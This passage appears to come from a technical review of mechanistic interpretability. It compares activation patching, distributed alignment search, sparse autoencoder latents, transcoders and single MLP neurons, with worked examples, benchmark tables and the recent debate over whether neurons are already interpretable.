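Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare every learned patch with a patch of the complete activation vector at the same place, which requires no learning. They prove that if the output responds roughly linearly and the activation space is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to the effect of patching the whole vector. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole vector only if patching the other parts moves the output in the opposite direction. In the example above, patching v changes the output by +2, patching u changes it by −2, and patching both leaves it unchanged.

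Training a direction to have a large effect favours such parts even when the whole layer has a real effect. In the three-neuron layer, patching along d lowers the preference for "are" by 18, the same as patching the whole layer. The neurons' output weights are 2, −1 and 3. Patching along a direction halfway between d and this weight vector lowers the preference by 20.2, while patching the remaining dimensions raises it by 2.2. DAS would select this direction over d if its loss kept falling as the effect grew.

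For a single pair of inputs, the largest possible effect of one direction, divided by the effect of the whole vector, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the change in activations and the direction to which the output responds most strongly. At 37 degrees, as in the three-neuron layer, the ratio is about 1.12. At 60 degrees it is 1.5.

The ratio can be much larger in trained models. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on the sentiment of film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, using the last residual vector before the output. Patching the learned direction had 3.0 times the effect of patching the whole vector. They changed only the training objective, so that it aimed to match the whole vector's effect instead of rewarding a larger one. Across fourteen models, this brought the direction's effect at this site close to the whole vector's. With the usual objective, learned directions also had effects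 at some sites inside the networks where patching the whole vector had no significant effect.

Interventions on a subspace can have inflated effects even in the residual stream. Intervening on the residual-stream direction for name order reduced the correct name's lead by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the complete residual vector. Other checks support that direction, but its larger effect is not evidence that it isolates name order more cleanly.

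### Keeping patched activations realistic

A patch can also mislead by creating activations that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common methods create such activations, including DAS and sparse autoencoders. They call the divergence harmless if later layers cannot respond to it, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. In a small network they constructed, adding the difference between two classes' average activations changed the predicted class, but only by activating a neuron that was inactive on every natural input.

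Grant and colleagues make patches more realistic by adding a term to the DAS loss that penalises the distance between the patched activations and an average of natural activations that have the intended values of each variable. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. They acknowledge that smaller distances do not rule out hidden pathways.

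Liu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so they did not change the models' answers. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on the added pathways when these produced unusual values in individual neurons. On subject–verb agreement, the share was 0.2% to 7% in GPT-2 and 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

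Distance from natural activations at the patched layer was a poor guide to whether a patch had worked through a genuine pathway. On the pronoun task, two distance measures ranked successes through the added pathways as more natural than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change can be enough to trigger a hidden pathway, while a genuine change of answer often needs a larger one. This is a problem for tools such as *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers. It flags patched activations that are far from normal ones and treats a flagged patch as harmful if it also has a large effect.

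A test further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen limited each later neuron to the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, then measured how much of the patch's effect disappeared. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this test scored 0.82 to 1.00 at identifying patches that succeeded through pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range. In the three larger models, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural.

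They also tried penalising unnatural downstream activations while training DAS in GPT-2. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that depended mainly on the added pathways fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the model's real gender subspace, nearly all its remaining successes still used the added pathways. The penalty is therefore much less useful when there is no real subspace to find.

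In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. This is limited reassurance, because the same test detected no more than 2.6% of successes through the in-range pathways. The patches were also in the residual stream, so the figures provide little evidence about the MLP layers where Makelov and colleagues expect the problem.

Another precaution is to choose subspaces without considering the effect of patching them. Huang and Hahn argue that their method, NDM, is less prone to this problem because it looks for subspaces that vary independently. In the worked example, v and u always have equal readings, so NDM should not separate them. NDM reduces the dependence between subspaces but does not remove it, so the subspaces it finds still need testing.

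### From a successful patch to a cause

A tool should call a subspace the cause of a prediction only if patching it changes that prediction in the expected way and the subspace also passes these tests:

- The patch works on inputs that played no part in finding the subspace.
- Its effect is no larger than the effect of patching the complete activation vector at the same place.
- The effect survives without the part of the subspace that later layers cannot use.
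- The effect survives when later neurons stay within their natural ranges.
- On ordinary inputs, earlier components write the feature into the subspace and later components read it.

A subspace can fail one of these tests even if the model uses it. For example, two mechanisms in the model may cancel, so that patching one has a larger effect than patching both. In that case the tool can still show what the patch did, without labeling the subspace as the cause. A subspace that passes all the tests may still not be the only cause, because another part of the model may be able to produce the same answer.

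Single neurons are less prone to the dormant-direction failure because the architecture fixes their axes. If n and q were neurons, patching either one would correctly show no effect. The misleading result appears only when a method can combine them into one direction.

But patching single neurons can fail in the same way if the neurons happen to lie along v and u. The two neurons would then have equal activations and opposite effects on every natural input, and patching one would change the output just as patching the learned direction did. Patching a single neuron can also create unrealistic activations. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Patching the first neuron's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that some neuron patches must produce activations outside the natural region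 unless that region is a box aligned with the neuron axes. Searching for the neurons or groups of neurons with the largest effects adds a further risk, because it favours neurons whose effects the rest of the layer would normally cancel.

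## Measured comparisons of neurons, learned features and subspaces

Researchers test whether neurons or learned features explain a behaviour better by building a circuit from each and comparing how many units the circuits need. In 2024, sparse autoencoder features clearly did better in this comparison. By 2026, neurons did about as well on the same kind of task, mainly because researchers read them at a different point in the MLP and scored them differently.

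### Two scores for a circuit

Let m be a measure of the behaviour, such as the preference for "are" over "is". Its value is m(M) in the intact model M, m(∅) after ablating every unit under study, and m(C) after ablating every unit outside the circuit C. The two standard scores are

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M∖C is the model after ablating the circuit itself. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite the name, lower completeness is better, because none of the behaviour should remain without the circuit.

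In the three-neuron layer, the preference was 2 × neuron 1 − neuron 2 + 3 × neuron 3, which is 12 at (5, 4, 2). Suppose the neurons average 4, 4 and 0 over many texts, and ablation sets them to these averages. Then m(∅), the preference with all three neurons ablated, is 8 − 4 + 0 = 4. A circuit containing only neuron 3 gives 8 − 4 + 6 = 10, so its faithfulness is (10 − 4)/(12 − 4), or 75%. Ablating only neuron 3 gives 10 − 4 + 0 = 6, so the circuit's completeness is (6 − 4)/(12 − 4), or 25%.

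A circuit containing only neuron 1 has a faithfulness of 25% when ablated neurons are set to their average activations. If they were set to zero instead, neuron 1 would score 83% and neuron 3 only 50%. Neuron 3 scores higher with averages because neuron 1 is nearly as active on other texts as on this one. Faithfulness figures are therefore comparable only between studies that ablate in the same way.

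In an additive example like this, the two scores always sum to 1, so completeness adds no information. It is informative when neurons are redundant. If the output is the larger of two neurons' activations, and both are 5 here but average 0, either neuron alone has a perfect faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, the worst possible score, because the other neuron still produces the whole output without it.

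### Dictionary features and output coordinates

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) compared SAE latents with neurons on subject–verb agreement in the small language model Pythia-70M. They used four types of sentence opening, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", and paired each opening with one whose subject was plural instead of singular, or the reverse. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer, each with 64 times as many latents as its input vector has coordinates. They estimated each latent's effect with integrated gradients and kept the latents whose effect exceeded a threshold. They found the neuron circuits by the same procedure, without SAEs.

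In the feature circuits, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half of it. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, but hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect.

The neurons in this test were coordinates of the SAEs' input vectors. These coordinates are not a privileged basis, so there is little reason to expect any one of them to represent grammatical number. The result shows that SAE latents are a much better unit than output coordinates, but the test did not include the MLP's hidden units.

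The SAEs also failed to reproduce 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Marks and colleagues added the missing part of the activations to the circuits as "error nodes", each of which counts as one node but contains a whole vector. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did limited damage.

A circuit small enough to read can leave out most of the behaviour. For subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for including nodes until 86 remained, few enough to label by hand. Some of these nodes detect the subject's number and promote matching verbs, while others detect the end of the clause and carry the number past it. The mechanism is plausible, but the circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21.

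### Reading neurons before the down-projection

Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. Their first change was to read the neurons before the down-projection, the matrix that returns an MLP's result to the width of the residual stream.

Suppose one neuron encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, and the down-projection spreads its activation evenly over four output coordinates, which later layers add back together. A circuit containing only that neuron has a faithfulness of 1, while a circuit of output coordinates has a faithfulness of 0.25 with one coordinate and needs all four to reach 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, the down-projection can spread each neuron's activation over 4,096 coordinates. Circuits built from neuron activations taken before the down-projection were about 100 times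 smaller than circuits built from MLP output coordinates.

Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the MLP's hidden units are a privileged basis. The attribution scores fit that explanation. They were more extreme before the down-projection than after it, so a few top neurons could account for more of the behaviour. High-scoring neurons were also spread through the model, while high-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers.

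These neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits, so the researchers changed the attribution method to close the remaining gap. They had been using integrated gradients, estimating the output's average rate of change in ten steps, each requiring a separate backward pass. Such estimates can be noisy in a deep network, and a noisy ranking adds irrelevant neurons to the circuit.

The replacement was relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari and colleagues developed at the same time and describe in *RelP* (2025). RelP first runs the model normally. It then treats the attention patterns, the scale factors in normalization and part of the MLP's activation function as constants, and uses one backward pass to calculate rates of change in this simplified model. Each neuron's score is its rate multiplied by the change in its activation between the singular and plural sentences.

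Llama's activation function, SiLU, shows why this helps. SiLU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. For an input of −2, that number is 0.12, so the output is −0.24. The slope at this point is −0.09, and multiplying it by the input gives a score of +0.18, which has the wrong sign. RelP treats the 0.12 as fixed, so its score is −2 × 0.12 = −0.24, exactly the output. Integrated gradients would also give the right answer, but only with enough steps. RelP also uses the halving rule described earlier.

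With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching SAE latents. RelP also slightly improved the circuits of MLP-output latents, but not those of residual-stream latents. Like DePass, RelP ignores a neuron's influence on attention patterns. This omission affects only which neurons RelP selects, because the researchers measured faithfulness and completeness by ablating units in the original model.

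The results were similar when neurons were chosen without using the paired sentences. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, neurons read before the down-projection were again competitive with SAE latents, and a wider SAE did not produce noticeably smaller circuits.

The figure of 200 counts the same neuron at two tokens as two nodes. The circuit contains only MLP neurons, so it leaves out the attention heads that move the subject's number to the verb's position. The circuit's connections are also far less sparse than its neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

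RelP's advantage may also be limited to small units. The researchers applied it to connections between whole MLPs and attention heads in Llama 3.1, and measured how far the resulting circuits were from reproducing the model's behaviour, with 0 as a perfect score. RelP averaged 0.08 over five tasks, the same as a standard method based on ordinary gradients.

### Neurons and transcoders

A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. Because it imitates the MLP's calculation, it is a closer match for the neurons than an SAE trained on MLP outputs, which describes the result of that calculation. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared transcoders with the MLP's own neurons, keeping only the most active neurons on each token, typically about 50. They counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as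 separate units.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Matching the original model's predictions | Neurons better, with a trained correction |
| Reconstructing the MLP's output | Transcoders better |
| Predicting 113 labelled properties from a few units | Neurons equal or better for all eight transcoders |
| Finding units for specific two-word phrases | Transcoders far better |
| Share of influence that passes through the chosen units | Depends on the type of transcoder |

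The first result depends on the correction, a matrix that adjusts the output of the remaining neurons. Without it, the neurons did worse than the transcoders, and their reconstruction error was larger than the variance of the output they were meant to reproduce. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the matrix partly to match the original model's predictions. Transcoders are normally trained only for reconstruction and sparsity, so some of the neurons' advantage may come from this extra training.

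A neuron can score well on a common measure of how accurately it predicts a phrase on a test set and still respond most strongly to something else. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers looked for the unit that best distinguished texts containing the phrase from other texts. The chosen neurons scored 0.988 on average, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But when the researchers looked at the text that activated each unit most, the transcoder features were responding to the target phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neurons in almost none.

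### Locating a known variable

A circuit shows which units a behaviour needs, but researchers may also want to know which units carry a particular piece of information. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests this by patching. For example, to answer a multiple-choice question, a model might have to work out the position of the correct answer and then retrieve its letter. The benchmark replaces the values of the units said to hold the position with their values from another question, and counts how often the model's answer changes as predicted.

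The researchers compared five ways of choosing what to patch in the residual stream. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace from examples of the intended result. Three methods use the same kind of examples only to learn which units to patch from a fixed set, which is coordinates in one method, PCA directions in another and SAE latents in the third. The simplest method patches the whole vector. The table gives the percentage of successful patches in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

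| Variable | DAS | Coordinates | PCA | SAE | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct answer | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Letter of the correct answer | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
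| Carrying the one in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

In every row, DAS has the highest average and SAE latents do worse than plain coordinates. The figures for the best layer are less informative, because patching the whole vector in one layer always transfers the answer's letter. A perfect score in that layer therefore doesn't show that a method has isolated anything.

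The "neurons" in Mueller and colleagues' comparison are coordinates of the residual stream. The method can patch many of them together, so their good results do not mean that individual coordinates are meaningful. The comparison does show that SAE latents are not automatically better at isolating a variable, even when compared with nearly arbitrary axes.

DAS outperforms coordinates, which supports using directions that mix coordinates. But DAS is also the only method that learns its directions from examples of the intended result, so the table does not separate the benefit of mixing from that of supervision. Half of the questions about cities ask about an attribute other than the patched one, so a patch for the continent, for example, must leave the model's answer about the country unchanged. This tests whether the patch is specific to one attribute, but not whether it works through the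 computation the model normally uses.

Later entries have raised some scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report one team's two extensions of DAS that add nonlinear functions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the simpler version raised the average from 75% to 84% for continents and from 58% to 70% for countries, but on carrying the one it scored 53%, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues caution that very flexible nonlinear methods can find variables that the model does not use.

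*From Directions to Regions* (2026) tests a method that learns directions from activations alone, without labels, and uses different local directions for different regions of activation space. A learned mask selects among these directions, as it does for SAE latents. The method beat DAS at locating the variable for a city's continent, and in Llama 3.1 8B it came within two points of DAS on the other variables tested. This suggests that the weak SAE results have more to do with SAEs than with the lack of labels.

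### Can neuron scores identify dispensable neurons?

RelP improved neuron circuits without changing the neurons themselves, so a poor result can come from the scores rather than the units. Eswar, Seth and colleagues tested scoring methods directly in *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026). They ranked the rows of the weight matrices in five language models by score, set the lowest-ranked rows to zero and measured the damage, then did the same with the highest-ranked rows. If the scores are good, zeroing the lowest-ranked rows should do little harm.

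They call each row of a weight matrix a neuron, but only some rows correspond to MLP neurons. Zeroing a row of a gated MLP's gate or up-projection matrix turns off one MLP neuron. Zeroing a row of the down-projection or an attention matrix removes one coordinate of that matrix's output.

The measure of damage was perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. These are results for Llama 3.1 8B after removing 30% of the rows:

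| Score | Similarity of rankings from 8 and 128 texts | Perplexity without lowest-ranked rows | Perplexity without highest-ranked rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Wanda (weights times size of inputs) | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.4 million |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.913 | 830 | 8.3 million |
| Integrated gradients and LRP combined | 0.945 | 66 | 1.5 million |

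Average activation and Wanda each rank the rows almost identically whether they use 8 texts or 128, yet removing the lowest-ranked rows destroys the model's performance, so a stable ranking doesn't show that the scores are right. Integrated gradients and LRP, which use the model's output, are far more accurate at finding rows that can be removed safely.

Eswar and colleagues summarise each method by subtracting the third column of the table from the fourth. This is a poor summary because the values in the fourth column are so much larger that they determine nearly all of the difference. LRP has the largest difference, although removing its lowest-ranked rows does over eight times as much damage as removing the rows integrated gradients ranks lowest. Average activation also has a large positive difference, although it fails the test.

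A control experiment raises a more serious doubt about LRP. It removed as many rows from each layer as each scoring method had, but chose the rows within each layer at random. With integrated gradients' row counts, random selection raised perplexity from 98 to 1,301, so that method's choice of individual rows clearly helped. With LRP's row counts, random selection lowered perplexity from 830 to 459. In this model, LRP was good at choosing how many rows to remove from each layer, but its choice of rows within layers was no better than random.

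Removing only the rows that both methods ranked in the lowest 30% brought perplexity down to 10.7. This was by far the safest choice in the audit, though it also removes fewer rows.

In a second experiment, Eswar and colleagues used scores that contrast harmful with harmless requests to find rows whose removal makes a model refuse the harmful ones. Integrated gradients and LRP chose largely different rows, but removing either set produced refusals. The audit therefore doesn't show that high-scoring rows are the only ones that matter. Yavuz similarly found that separate groups of neurons can each change the same answer.

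### What people find easier to understand

People may find a unit easy to understand even if it has little effect on the model, so researchers need to test readability separately from effect. Most of the evidence from vision models comes from two-choice image tests like the one Colin and colleagues gave to 481 people. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) also describes this method.

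In Colin and colleagues' results, learned directions were easier to understand than neurons in both classifiers. Guessing gives 50%, so the scores are best compared by how far they exceed that. Neurons were still fairly understandable, with a margin over guessing about 75% as large as the directions' margin in ResNet50 and 86% as large in VGG16.

Choosing between two images is fairly easy, because a participant can often pick the right one from a vague impression, such as "something furry". *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) asked people to click where they expected a feature to appear in a new image, or to describe the feature in their own words. These tasks would give a more demanding comparison of neurons and directions.

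For language models, crowdworkers in the study by Marks and colleagues rated SAE latents as significantly more interpretable than neurons. But these neurons were the same output coordinates as in the circuit experiment, so the ratings do not apply to hidden MLP units. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested hidden units with an automated measure of how easily one unit's examples can be told from another's. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came only from their strongest activations, and noticeably worse when the examples came from the full range of activations.

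Marks and colleagues also tested whether readable units are useful. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on data in which every professor was male and every nurse female, so the classifier relied heavily on gender. A person then read the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. The researchers compared this with two automatic methods, which used additional labelled data to remove the SAE latents or neurons most responsible for the classifier's use of gender. They tested all the versions on data where profession and gender were unrelated:

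| What they removed | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender (50% is ideal) | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Neurons, chosen automatically | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SAE latents, chosen automatically | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SAE latents, chosen by a person | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |

The person did at least as well as the automatic method without the extra labels. The readings were accurate enough to support a successful intervention, which is stronger evidence than a high rating. The lead over neurons is less conclusive because it again involves output coordinates.

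### What makes a comparison fair

Researchers comparing neurons with learned features should take both from the same part of the model. A residual-stream latent can reflect everything that earlier attention and MLP layers have written, while an MLP neuron reflects the calculation of a single MLP. If the latent does better, it may be because of its location rather than how it was learned. The hundredfold difference in circuit size shows that neurons before and after the down-projection are not interchangeable either.

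A comparison should also apply the same attribution method, and preferably several, to both kinds of unit. Switching from integrated gradients to RelP helped neurons more than SAE latents, so using only integrated gradients would have underestimated the neurons.

Counting each error node as one node can hide most of a circuit's size. In Pythia-70M, an error node in the residual stream is a vector of 512 numbers. A circuit with 90 latents and 10 of these error nodes has 100 nodes, but it preserves 90 + 10 × 512 = 5,210 numbers, more than three times as many as a circuit of 1,500 neurons. *RelP* warns that error nodes are fundamentally different from single neurons. Researchers should report results with and without error nodes, as Marks and colleagues did.

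Finally, a study should state which parts of each method were trained on labels or on the model's output. DAS learns its directions from such data, while the benchmark's other methods learn only which units to select. Shabalin and Piotrowski's neurons needed a trained correction. The patch-flipping tests of DRSA were similarly uneven, because the researchers optimised the subspaces for relevance but grouped the neurons by concept.

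By these standards, the study by Arora and colleagues is the strongest evidence that neurons can match SAE latents. It applied the same attribution methods to both, and it counted each error node as a single unit, a choice that favours the SAEs. The case for supervised subspaces over neurons is less settled because the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares DAS with residual-stream coordinates, not with MLP neurons read before the down-projection.

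## The argument for returning to single neurons

Arora and colleagues showed that circuits of MLP neurons can be as small as circuits of SAE latents. But a short list of neurons explains a prediction only if someone can say what each neuron does. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire and in a fellowship program at Anthropic argued that this is usually possible.

### Were the famous examples misread?

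The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers misinterpreted this neuron and similar cases, some of which he had helped to publish. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars. Researchers could check this by testing whether other V shapes activate it too. Even if other V shapes do, the network needs other neurons to predict "cat", because this one does not distinguish cats from cars.

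A second famous example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, for later layers to read back out. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads this combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the structure they described. If he is right, the combination varied with the car feature but had no effect on the output, like the disconnected direction in the patching example.

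Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping the model size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he judged 99% to 100% of those in the retrained model's last layer easily interpretable. He blames the original result on an architecture whose deep layers trained poorly and on weak tools for inspecting them.

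He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. If superposition were the cause, the smaller networks should instead have packed more unrelated things into each neuron. The toy networks of 2022 mostly could not learn broader categories, because Elhage and colleagues usually generated the features independently. The comparison across sizes is the strongest part of the vision evidence because the two explanations predict different results. Still, it relies on Cammarata's own judgment of what is interpretable, and he calls the essay an informal working hypothesis.

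### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, then to things related to those. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each string is closely related to the one before it, but someone who saw only the first and last would think they had nothing in common.

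Under superposition, a neuron's attribution score is ambiguous, and researchers can infer almost nothing about the neuron's other meanings from one of them, so they train a second model to separate them. The score is still ambiguous if the meanings grew out of each other, but researchers can then look for related meanings or follow the neuron through training. When Cammarata followed the least legible neurons in InceptionV1's original architecture, he found them spreading into neighboring concepts.

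### Poles and the 90% estimate

Cammarata's best-known figure is a count of poles instead of neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In a gated MLP, activations can be strongly negative. For example, if a neuron's two weighted sums are 2 and −3, the SiLU function turns the 2 into 1.76, and multiplying by −3 gives an activation of about −5.3. A strong negative activation changes the residual stream in the opposite direction from a strong positive one, so the two poles can have different roles.

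In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. By contrast, when Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a one-layer model on a 14-point scale in 2023, the median neuron scored 0. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. These studies used different models, tools and definitions, so the figures don't show how much the neurons themselves differ.

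The estimate also depends on how many weak activations an audit includes, as Cammarata acknowledges. One of his examples is a neuron for the *Titanic*, whose weaker activations include stories about other voyages and technologies of the period. Suppose that, out of 1,000 recorded activations, 5 are near 10 on texts about the *Titanic*, 45 are near 3 on texts about other voyages, and the rest are near zero. An audit of activations above half the maximum would include only the 5 *Titanic* texts, and so only one topic. An audit of the top 3% would also include 25 texts about other voyages. Leaving out weak activations can also hide superposition, as it would in the toy networks whose neurons mixed several features only when weakly active.

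Audits can also make neurons look worse than they are. Some apparently unrelated activations of the *Titanic* neuron came just before the word "boat". The tool did not detect the connection because it used only the preceding text. In small samples that he examined more closely, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations.

### What Goodfire's tests measured

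Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested these ideas on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). This mixture-of-experts model divides each MLP into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

The researchers first removed the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each forward pass. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. For a starting loss of 2, that would be an increase of 0.058, or about 6% in perplexity. The model therefore depends mainly on a small share of its expert neurons at any one time, but which neurons these are changes from token to token.

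Removing the weakest activations is an easy test, because a neuron's contribution to the residual stream is proportional to its activation. Average loss can also hide damage to particular abilities. The paper includes a section on restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, which suggests that the ablation had harmed reasoning.

The test was also easy because it left one expert untouched. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the model has a shared expert that processes every token. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but about 18% of all active neurons when the shared expert is included. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same increase in loss. This is still a small share, but about one and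 a half times the original 7.8%.

Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped these connections into "modes", each with a distinct role in the model's computation. Most neurons had only one mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. An appendix describes an exception, a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

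Modes are based on a neuron's connections, so texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing on each. A neuron can therefore have one mode and still be polysemantic in the usual sense. Tigges and colleagues chose this approach deliberately and treat the similarity of the texts as secondary. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways. In the detection test, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is easy because random text rarely has anything to do with the neuron's subject. Given only the description "ships", a judge could tell passages about the *Titanic* from passages about tax law, but not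 from passages about other shipwrecks.

The 95% figure is also a poor guide to how reliable the predictions would be for a rare neuron. Suppose the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it does not, and the neuron fires on 1 passage in 1,000. Among 1,000 passages, the judge would usually find the one on which the neuron fires, but it would also wrongly select about 50 others.

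A harder test was to simulate the neuron's activation at each token from its description. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron the simulated values could repair. They repaired 73% of the repairable damage, but only for strong activations. For example, if ablation raises the loss by 0.10 and a perfect simulation of the strong activations would remove 0.08 of that, a score of 73% means removing about 0.058, or 58% of the total damage.

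The descriptions also helped models write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. A description can therefore identify something that reliably activates a neuron, but it may not cover everything that does.

All these results depend on which texts the researchers used. The LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by testingthewaters, argues that explanations are most useful when a model behaves unexpectedly. It proposes testing them on random words, strings that trigger odd behaviour, system prompts, attempts to bypass safeguards, and new patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. An explanation that works well on ordinary text could fail on any of these.

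### A smaller share but a larger number

The ablation result came from a single model, so inneratom-ai measured 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each one, they found how many neurons it must keep on each token to limit the increase in loss to 2.9%. The table shows the results for dense models, which have no separate experts:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
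|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger in all four families. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

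The number of neurons matters more than the share to someone trying to explain a prediction, because they have to examine the neurons themselves. Preserving all the model's predictions takes 286,000 neurons, but Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 to explain its choice between a singular and a plural verb.

The post also questions whether expert neurons are as selective as they look. In two mixture-of-experts models, they seemed unusually selective only on tokens that the router had sent to their expert. For example, if the router sends an expert only recipes, a neuron that responds to "cup" will seem specific to cooking, because it never receives texts about football trophies. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, which means that much of their apparent selectivity comes from the sorting. This may not apply to Goodfire's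 results, because inneratom-ai has not repeated the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where routing depends much less on the token itself.

Other researchers doubt that Cammarata's claims change much. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant update. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. All three commented on the essay about three weeks or more before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements.

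Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true. A researcher might know the main job of almost every neuron but not how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce a word. The detection, simulation and synthesis tests checked individual descriptions, so they don't address this criticism.

### Reading what a neuron writes

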